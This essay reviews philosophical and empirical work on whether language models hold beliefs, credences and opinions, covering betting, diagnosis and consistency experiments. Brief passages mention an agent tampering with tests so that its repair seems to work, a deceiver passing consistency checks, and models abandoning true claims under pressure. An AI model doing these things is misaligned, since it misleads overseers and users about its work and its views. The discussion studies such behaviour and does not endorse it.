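In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of belief instead. They say that nearly all of these theories require some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they look for both.

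They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their main examples is a small language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game with 64 squares. Nobody gave the model the rules or described the board. Even so, a probe could read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Other studies show that changing a model's internal states changes its output.

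Dispositions to act are harder to establish, because beliefs affect action only in combination with desires. Robert Stalnaker defined the two together, so that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or she may enjoy getting wet. A model that calls Madrid the capital of Spain may believe it and aim to inform the user, or it may believe that the capital is Seville and aim to mislead. An interpretationist has to find the combination of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of many actions.

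Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a text-only model's narrow range of actions does not rule out beliefs and desires, since a person who could act only by writing could still have them. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had already been the proposer. A player who had learned to see the game from the other side might behave like this, but so might a system trained on descriptions of such players.

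Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and change the plan when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a particular file and wants to remove it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies rather than unified aims. The first two don't seem very serious. An employee's manager may tell her what to work on, and a man who forgets everything overnight still has beliefs during the day. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because there may be no consistent set of beliefs and desires to attribute to the agent.

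Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to their case. A small change in a question's wording can make a model behave very differently. One of their two replies is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between a model and an instance. But this reply doesn't help if the answers also change within a conversation.

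The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its words vary because they don't always match its beliefs. On this view the model might still have beliefs, but its statements would be much worse evidence of them. The reply could also explain too much, because almost any statement fits some desire. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for dispositions to act is suggestive but not decisive. They expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have much less behaviour to judge by than they have for people.

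### Attributing a mind by default

Grzankowski and colleagues turn the pen-pal argument into a rule that we should attribute mental states to a system that seems to have them, unless there is a defeater. A defeater is a reason to stop relying on evidence that would otherwise be good. A wall that looks red is probably red, but if you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour. Similarly, a user who takes ELIZA for a good listener may change her mind when she learns that it mostly turns her own sentences into questions.

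The rule gives some weight to the fact that many people describe language models as knowing and believing things. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that all these people could be wrong. But they think ordinary usage is evidence about what a word like "belief" means, and that a theory that departs from it needs justification. They compare "belief" to "plant". Biologists have found that kelp isn't a plant, but ordinary usage still helps determine which natural group the word refers to.

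They apply the rule to belief, knowledge and desire, but not to conscious experience. Their reason is that some plausible theories set very low requirements for belief. On Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism, for example, a system has a belief if it has an internal state with the right content, causes and effects. Consciousness seems to require more, and many theorists think it takes a high degree of integration, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness, which are hard to establish even in clever animals. Training on human reports also easily explains a model's reports of experience.

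If Fodor's account is wrong about human belief, it is unclear why it should matter that models meet its conditions. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the account would still describe a real, simpler kind of mental state, which they call F-belief. Human beliefs might be F-beliefs with extra features, such as an emotional side. This reply makes the conclusion easier to defend but weaker. A sceptic could accept that models have F-beliefs but deny that F-beliefs are what we attribute to a person who says that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

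Whether belief requires consciousness is also disputed. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise on finding that it is false. On that view, a system with no experiences could be a borderline believer at best, so belief would require more than the rule assumes.

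### Unreliable answers as a defeater

Unreliable performance is one of the main defeaters that critics propose. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which the ability is sufficient.
2. The model does badly on some task of this type.
3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

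The weak point is inferring that a model lacks an ability because it does badly on a task. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, such as knowing the rules of a grammar, from performance, which is how someone uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired person can lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. A language model's performance can also fall below its competence, for example because a task makes an unrelated demand or because two internal mechanisms interfere with each other.

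Psychologists already make this allowance for people. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave 1,156 people and GPT-3 short stories about false beliefs. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves, and Anna moves it to a basket. The reader then has to complete "Sean thinks the book is in the". People were right 82.7% of the time and GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, but the human figure excludes 513 people who got a simple question about the story wrong. Before any exclusions, human accuracy was 55.8%. The excluded people probably weren't paying attention, and nobody would conclude from their answers that they had no idea what a false belief is.

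People also make systematic mistakes when they are trying to answer correctly. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. Many also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Early language models often made the same mistake.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare these lapses to a well-known failure of language models on a riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on the boy says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died or the surgeon was a man. They apparently matched the question too quickly to a familiar answer, as people do with the Moses question.

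These comparisons show that an isolated failure is weak evidence against an ability, but they don't justify dismissing every failure. A good explanation in terms of performance should predict where the failures will occur. For example, the division of words into tokens explains why a model might miscount letters, but not why it might give three different capitals for Spain.

Asking the same question repeatedly can help to tell a slip from a missing ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. Suppose also that when researchers ask each question five times in slightly different words, the model gets only 86% of them right all five times. If the model lacked the ability to answer a few of the questions, it would fail those every time, and the two scores would be about the same. The gap suggests that the model can answer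 some of the questions but doesn't do so reliably. Occasional slips would be enough to explain the gap, because a model with a 97% chance of answering correctly on each of five independent attempts has a 0.97⁵, or about 86%, chance of getting all five right.

Slips like these would be fairly weak evidence against the claim that the model has beliefs in general, since people make them too. Inconsistency is a stronger objection to attributing a particular belief. If a model's answers about the same picture vary between "the cup is empty" and "the cup is full" across attempts, there is little reason to treat either answer as its belief.

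### Block's look-up machine

A system could also be perfectly consistent and still not think. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written out all the sensible conversations that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and sends the next line. Asked for the capital of Spain, it replies "Madrid", and it can defend the answer, plan a trip there and make a joke about the traffic. Block concluded that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, because the machine never works anything out.

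If pure interpretationism is true, this machine has beliefs, because we could predict its replies very well by attributing beliefs to it. Block argued from such cases that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, a view known as psychologism.

One response is to accept the consequence. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel discusses theories on which only outward behaviour matters, and notes that on these theories even a lump of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved as a believer would. Schwitzgebel's own theory also includes conscious experience, but gives no role to the underlying mechanism.

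Schwitzgebel defends leaving internal machinery out of the definition of belief by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan acts, feels and reasons in all the same ways but has very different internal machinery. If you were buying either of them a birthday present, you would want a word for what they have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks that word is "belief", though we could reserve it for Trina and say that Jordan only "schmelieves". This is a good reply for Jordan, who has feelings and draws conclusions, but it is less convincing for Block's machine, which does neither.

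Another response is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge chooses from just 1,000 sensible messages at each turn. After 20 turns there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. After 27 turns there are 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. By comparison, GPT-3 has about 175 billion (1.75 × 10¹¹) weights. So any real system that can keep up a long and varied conversation must produce at least some of its replies without looking them up.

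Block could accept the arithmetic, since his point was about what intelligence is, not what engineers can build. Those who make this reply also concede something to him. If good conversation impresses us because a look-up table couldn't manage it, then behaviour is very good evidence of what is going on inside, but it isn't enough on its own.

A small network that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 shows how behaviour can provide this evidence. They trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and could do new sums too. It answered the training sums correctly in both periods, so only its answers to new sums could show the change. The Othello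 model passed a similar test. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the model played equally well after one that the researchers had left out of its training.

A language model may look up some answers and work out others. It could easily look up "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but that wouldn't show that it lacks the belief, because people also recall capitals instead of working them out.

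### The duck test and axiomatic rejection

Trott and colleagues describe two opposite reactions to GPT-3's results on the stories about Sean. One is the duck test, the idea that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. Researchers have used false-belief tasks to argue that infants and apes understand what others believe, so on this view a model that passes should get the same credit. The other is axiomatic rejection, the view that a language model can't have this ability because of the kind of thing it is, for example because it lacks a body or a social life. If a model passes, those who hold this view conclude only that the test is bad.

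A defender of the duck test should be willing to give up an attribution if a simpler explanation predicts the behaviour equally well. Two cues in the experiment could form part of such an explanation. GPT-3 was more likely to choose the box if the story mentioned the box before the basket. It also leaned towards the box when the last sentence said where Sean "thinks" the book is, perhaps because people often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be false. But these cues don't explain everything, because whether Sean had seen Anna move the book still made a difference after the researchers allowed for them.

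Trott and colleagues point out that no behaviour could show axiomatic rejection to be wrong. Its supporters could still change their minds if they met a good argument that belief doesn't require a body, or decided that a robot with a language model inside it has a body. So someone who says in advance which requirement matters is open to correction, unlike someone who adds a new requirement whenever a machine meets the last one, or a defender of the duck test who excuses every failure as a lapse in performance.

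Tomer Ullman takes a position in between, holding that false-belief tests can be valid for people even if they aren't valid for language models. This makes sense if people pass the tests by thinking about beliefs and models pass them in some other way. Researchers could investigate that by looking inside the models, but they would also have to decide how similar a model's process needs to be to a person's. Block warned that judging only by behaviour may attribute minds to things that lack them, while insisting on the details of human psychology would exclude minds unlike ours. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and it isn't obvious whether this discomfort is part of believing or just a feature of human psychology.

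Trott and colleagues recommend a method from research on animals, without choosing between these views. A chimpanzee that seems to know when a rival can't see some food may only be reacting to the rival's closed eyes. If it reacts the same way to a barrier and to a turned head, which look different, it is more likely to be keeping track of what the rival can see. They suggest drawing the same conclusion about a language model that handles false beliefs across equally varied tasks, provided that we would draw it about people.

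### Quasi-beliefs and belief*

Some philosophers avoid the dispute by introducing a word that both sides can use. Chalmers calls language models quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, which leaves open whether it really believes it. Chalmers acknowledges that even a system as simple as a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can have quasi-beliefs.

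Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this postpones the important question of whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief, which Congdon thinks philosophers must eventually answer. Even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, but ELIZA and a modern language model seem to differ in kind and not just in degree.

Schwitzgebel had proposed a more demanding notion, belief*, in a blog post of 30 November 2023, which Chalmers cites in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The asterisk marks that the word implies nothing about consciousness. In Schwitzgebel's later article, a language model believes* that Madrid is the capital of Spain, for example, if it meets conditions like these:

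- It consistently says so when asked.
- It often says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it.
- It draws obvious conclusions from the fact together with its other beliefs*.
- All this remains fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against the fact.

The conditions are deliberately vague, as they are for personality traits. Nobody can say exactly how many parties someone must enjoy to count as an extravert.

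In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that models of that time probably had no belief* about this, although they probably did believe* that Paris is the capital of France. More recent models are more reliable, so they presumably have many more beliefs*, but the same test applies to each one.

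This notion settles part of the dispute, because researchers can find out whether a model believes* that Madrid is the capital of Spain by asking it about Spain in many different ways. It also implies that a single correct answer is some evidence that the model meets the first condition, but much less evidence that it meets the others.

Belief* leaves open whether models have beliefs in the fuller sense that includes experience, and whether Block was right that the process matters. Schwitzgebel expects people to stop caring about the asterisk. If a hospital robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, and someone has moved them, it will be natural to say that the robot thinks they are still there. Over time, this may become the ordinary meaning of "believes".

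A word's meaning can change in this way without anyone discovering anything new about the things it describes. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and people began using it for machines because the machines did the same job. If "belief" changes in the same way, it will be true to say that language models have beliefs. But as Schwitzgebel notes, people who still want to ask whether a machine is conscious will need other words.

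## Whether what models say predicts what they choose

Most of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* concern what a model says. With people, we also compare what they say with what they choose, and researchers have begun to do the same with language models. They ask a model how likely something is, then give it a decision that should depend on the answer.

### Three ways of measuring confidence

The comparison requires a figure for the model's confidence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence in claims such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They warn that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them.

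The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. It might answer "75%", but the program picks tokens partly by chance, so the same model could have answered 60% or 90%.

Another method is to ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. If "David Fincher" comes up 95 times, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on settings that the researcher chooses, such as the temperature, T. The network gives each token a raw score, x, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

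pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / (e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T) + …)

Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no", and at a temperature of 1 it says "yes" 75% of the time. It would say "yes" 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 63% of the time at 2. Changing the temperature hasn't made the model any surer about Fincher. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens, but they still see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief. In people it often doesn't, since someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will probably say "Fincher" every time.

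The remaining method uses the token probabilities directly. Hofweber and colleagues' formula, for example, divides the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". Keeling and Street object that this kind of formula omits replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. It isn't clear how to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". The probabilities also change if the researcher asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

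The measurements may still be right despite these objections, but nobody has established that they are. Comparing them with a model's choices is one way to test them.

### Bets that contradict a model's confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether any of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured each model's confidence, using both its stated figure and its token probabilities, then told it the market's odds and asked it to bet. If a model's confidence that an event will happen is 60% and the market's odds imply 30%, the model should bet that the event will happen.

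At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its measured confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. The models could do the arithmetic, because when Pal and colleagues offered skewed odds on a fair coin, six of the seven always chose the right side. Models also mostly chose the same side whether the researchers told them to value each extra dollar equally or to value it less as they got richer, so their bets weren't random.

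The models received the market's odds only when betting, which complicates the result. A sensible forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely may lower her estimate when she learns that the market says 30%. This could explain a smaller bet or no bet, but not a bet against the event.

Two other tests found milder mismatches. In one, the models answered trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592, and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their measured confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and almost absent for some models. In the other, the researchers told each model that its answer was wrong. The models were somewhat more likely to abandon answers they were less confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best at this, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller models.

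A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Calibration hardly predicted how consistently models acted on their confidence (the average correlation was 0.17). Performance on the task was a better predictor (0.51).

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. The measurements may miss the confidence that the model acts on, as Keeling and Street feared, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both probably contribute. The second explanation would be worse for the claim that models have beliefs, because the model would have no single degree of belief to report.

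Other studies also give mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test that penalises wrong answers and lets models decline to answer. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that is 60% confident should decline, because answering would lose it 3 points on average. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalties made answering a bad choice. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models overestimated their chances of success at tasks but made roughly rational decisions given those estimates.

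### What a stated probability leaves out

Researchers who say that a model bet wrongly have to assume that it wanted to win. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that don't require knowing what the model wants. The four diagnostic tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases in each and five repetitions. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

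One test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% probability of illness, then diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy. If the probability reflects all of this information, about 30% of each group should turn out to be ill. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill, the diagnoses reflect information that the probability doesn't include.

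Yamin and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To see how much information the stated probability left out, the researchers predicted who was ill from that probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others.

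The other test is whether a model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six, the results were compatible with such a shift but did not establish it. In one, Llama on the fever cases, the choices violated the pattern.

Failing the first test is weak evidence that a model has no beliefs. If a model's estimate is 40% but it writes "30%", its diagnosis may reflect information that the written figure leaves out. A doctor who rounds her estimates to the nearest 10% would have the same problem. The failure shows that the stated figure is an imperfect summary of what guides the model's choices. Passing both tests wouldn't prove belief either. Yamin and colleagues say that a pass is closer to failing to refute the model's report than to confirming it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

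### Changing a belief when the evidence changes

We also expect beliefs to respond to evidence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a model take evidence into account. They measured how far each update departed from the one that Bayes' theorem requires, given the model's own probabilities. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on practical tasks.

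This can happen because Bayes' theorem doesn't correct mistaken assumptions. Suppose a model treats a cough as ten times as likely in people with flu as in people without it, when it is really only twice as likely. A cough should raise a 50% probability of flu to about 67%. A model that applied Bayes' theorem to its mistaken assumption would give 91%, while one that guessed 70% would be less consistent but more accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are partly wrong. People also have inaccurate and inconsistent beliefs, so neither fault shows that a model has no beliefs.

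Consistency within one conversation can also mislead. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. But a model can read its earlier answers in a conversation and make the next one fit, so consistency there is weaker evidence that it had a stable estimate before it answered.

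The comparison can also include internal states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that, in repeated games with hidden information, beliefs read from a model's internal activity at first followed Bayesian updating more closely than its stated beliefs did. In those early rounds, the model's statements were a poor indication of how well it was processing the evidence. Both sets of beliefs became less Bayesian as the games went on.

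### One number behind sixteen answers

A single answer may be a poor measure of a belief, but researchers can combine many answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number, z, that each answer reflects imperfectly. They ask whether the z they infer from some of a model's answers can predict the others.

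They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who secretly belongs to the werewolf team. The rest described social science experiments, and the model predicted which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

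Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers for each case. Three were judgments of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five descriptions from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. In one, the model only had to decide whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in three groups of four. The model was given a probability threshold in one group, how bad one kind of mistake was relative to the other in another, and the terms of a bet in the third.

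Without restrictions, one number could fit any set of answers. Its digits could simply list them, so that z = 0.1011… would mean yes, no, yes, yes and so on. Smolin and Wilder therefore require that a higher z always make a "yes" more likely, according to a simple formula:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z, with b greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Each question has its own a and b, which are the same for every case. The model's stated probability must also equal z on average, so the scale of z is not arbitrary. Given z, the 16 answers must be independent of one another, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

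The researchers estimated these quantities from some cases and used them to predict others. In one version they inferred z from the three likelihood judgments and predicted the 13 decisions. In another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often they put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain.

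For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² was 60% to 90%. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the formula also made accurate predictions for a domain, or a way of posing the decision, that the researchers had left out when estimating it. This would be hard to explain if each answer were an isolated piece of text.

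For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. This partly answers Keeling and Street, who wanted a reason to think that reported confidence tracks something in the model. Here it tracks whatever predicts the model's choices, although that might not be a credence.

Pal and colleagues' results probably differ partly because they tested older models. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also asked for reasoning before every answer, while one of Pal and colleagues' measures required the model to reply with a single letter. In addition, Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best possible one, but a choice can be predictable from z without being the best.

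### What a refused bet would show

One of the bets in the kidney cases wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. Declining it leaves the score unchanged. If p is the probability that he has the disease, the expected gain from accepting is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The bet is therefore worth taking whenever p is above 1/3. A model that outputs a probability of 60% should accept, because the expected gain is 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 points.

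If the model refuses the bet, then either it wasn't 60% confident or it wasn't successfully trying to get as many points as possible on average, but the refusal doesn't show which. The model might be averse to losses, or its training might have made it reluctant to gamble on someone's health. It might have misread the terms, or written "60%" partly by chance. People turn down favourable bets too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the outcome.

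A pattern of choices can distinguish some of these explanations. The table shows how often three imaginary models would accept the bet, using the formula from the last section with invented values. One accepts at about the right point, one requires a probability of around 70%, and one chooses without regard to z.

| z | Follows the odds | Cautious | Unrelated to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | under 1% | 50% |
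| 0.6 | 99% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 90% | 50% |

The cautious model usually refuses at 60%, but its choices still depend strongly on z. Only the behaviour in the last column would be good evidence that the model's estimate doesn't affect its bets. Even then, the estimate might affect its other decisions.

Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often behaved somewhat like the cautious one. These models might need a higher z to accept a bet than to recommend screening, even when the two decisions had equivalent payoffs. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call the difference irrational, since an aversion to risk could justify it. They suggest that even the weaker models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold as probabilities, much as someone can think rain is fairly likely without thinking of a percentage.

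### What a sceptic could accept

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still doubt that they show belief. A hospital program could calculate a kidney risk score from a patient's age, weight and medical history, then answer each of the 16 questions by comparing the score with the threshold for that question. If z were the score, it would predict the program's answers almost perfectly, but few people would say that the program believed the patient was ill.

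An interpretationist can treat the program like the thermometer, since a short formula predicts everything the program does, whereas nobody has a similarly short formula for a language model. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the model's beliefs depend on how good our other explanations are. A representationalist would instead look for an internal state that matched z and test whether changing that state shifted all 16 answers together.

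The model also sees the patient's profile again with every question, so it may work out a new estimate each time. In that case z would describe a reliable tendency to reach similar estimates from the same facts, rather than a belief the model keeps between questions. A dispositionalist might count that tendency as a belief, but someone who thinks a belief has to persist would want to know whether anything remains once the profile is removed.

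The results are therefore stronger evidence that a model's answers are connected than that it has beliefs. They would be very unlikely if what the model says and what it chooses had nothing in common, but a model that bases both on a shared estimate that falls short of a belief could produce them as easily as a model with beliefs.

The experiments are also narrow. Each case has one yes-or-no unknown and asks for one decision at a time, whereas people's beliefs combine over long periods and affect decisions nobody asked about. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a longer task, in which models chose one experiment after another. The models' stated beliefs correlated well with the experiments they chose, and they gave new results more weight than a rational agent would.

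### Whether an agent's actions are an independent check

Van Dijk and colleagues worried that with a text-only model we can check words only against more words. Agents that book hotels and repair programs may not solve this problem, because the model itself still only writes text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary computer code that calls the model and operates tools for it. To book a hotel, the model writes a command and the harness carries it out. The hotel's reply then goes back to the model as more input.

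The model's part in the booking is therefore also text. The same network produces this text and the model's statements, and training on examples might explain both. Patients like S.A. gave researchers evidence that depended much less on language.

Even so, an action expressed in words can be a useful check, as the hotel booking near the Spanish parliament illustrated. The action just has to be one that could have conflicted with what the model said. Pal and colleagues' models show that a model's choices can conflict with its stated confidence, even though it produces both as text.

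If a coding agent writes that the bug is in the date function and then edits that function, it may just be following its own earlier sentence. Researchers can avoid this by starting two copies from the same point, asking one where the bug is, and having the other repair the program without being asked that question. If, across many unfamiliar programs, the second copy edits the place the first one named, the agreement can't come from either copy reading the other's answer. Yamin and colleagues separated probabilities from decisions for a similar reason.

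Unlike a second answer, the results of an action include information that the model didn't write. A model can write that its repair works, but the test results come from running the code, unless the model has tampered with the tests. An agent that looks elsewhere for the fault when the tests fail has responded to information from outside its own output, as in Shanahan's example of the pot of water. A passed test shows that the repair was right but not why the agent chose it, so it is limited evidence of what the agent believed.

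People's actions are convincing evidence of their beliefs partly because people stand to lose something if they're wrong. Someone who bets her savings on a horse probably thinks it will win. When a model loses an imaginary point, or even books the wrong hotel, it loses nothing that we know it cares about. We can still learn whether the same information guides its words and its choices, but we can't assume that it makes its choices more carefully than its statements.

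## Whether models have opinions, and whose they would be

People can stake something on what they say, just as they can on a bet. If a woman tells her colleagues that a merger will fail and it succeeds, they will remember what she said. Dennett distinguished taking a position in this way from believing something. Because people take positions in words, language models might seem better suited to having opinions than beliefs.

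### Taking a stand on a sentence

Dennett, developing an idea of the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, compared having an opinion to betting that a sentence is true, which only a creature with language can do. A dog can believe there is food in its bowl, but it can't hold the opinion that dinner ought to be earlier. Our beliefs often change gradually without our noticing, whereas we usually make up our minds to accept a sentence, and other people can then ask us to defend it.

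Someone's opinion can also conflict with what she believes. Zheng and colleagues describe a woman on a glass skywalk. Inspection results and her own safe crossings give her good grounds for saying that it is safe, but she steps back and still expects the glass to give way. In Dennett's terms, she has the opinion that the skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. On an account of assertion that Zheng and colleagues take from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, she may properly say that it is safe because it would be reasonable for her to believe it.

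S.A., the retired police officer who lost his grammar, knew a great deal but could no longer put much of it into sentences or defend it in an argument. A language model with opinions but no beliefs would be nearly his opposite, but it is hard to see what would make its output a bet that a sentence is true rather than just the sentence. The woman on the skywalk isn't an example of opinion without any belief, because she lacks only one belief. Her opinion depends on others, such as what the inspectors found, and she understands the sentence she accepts. Dennett also treated opinions as an addition to a mind that already had beliefs.

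A weaker requirement is easier to test. Anything with an opinion should take roughly the same position however someone words the question, and should keep it unless there is a good reason to change. A model that fails this test doesn't have an opinion on the question, whatever we decide about its beliefs.

### What surveys of models measure

Early researchers gave models opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American surveys to nine models and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one of these models gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

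In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) questioned whether such surveys measure opinions at all. They gave models a popular online quiz made up of 62 political statements to agree or disagree with. Models often did not choose a side unless the prompt forced them to. Their forced answers changed with the method of forcing and with small changes of wording, and could differ from the answers they gave when free to write at length.

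People's answers to polls also depend on wording, especially on subjects they have hardly thought about, and models seem to be similar. Jared Moore and colleagues tested models by rewording questions, translating them and changing their format. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reports that the models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. A model may therefore have something like an opinion about whether vaccines work, but no view of capital punishment stable enough to count as an opinion.

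*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so the score reflects how well a model's answers fit together rather than how many facts it knows. Model size alone didn't improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, although it also led to more logical failures.

Models' descriptions of their own character are a poor guide to what they do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then tasks that the traits should have affected. Post-training made the questionnaire answers more stable, but they did not reliably predict behaviour. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed how it described itself but had little or no consistent effect on how it behaved. Consistent answers about a trait such as agreeableness may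 therefore show only that the model has learned to answer questionnaires consistently.

### Giving way under pressure

Sokol and colleagues tested whether models would abandon claims that most people would hardly consider giving up, rather than casual answers on topics such as capital punishment. They chose five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5, and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. After a model rejected one of these, the researchers tried 20 ways of getting it to accept the falsehood, one after another in the same conversation. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

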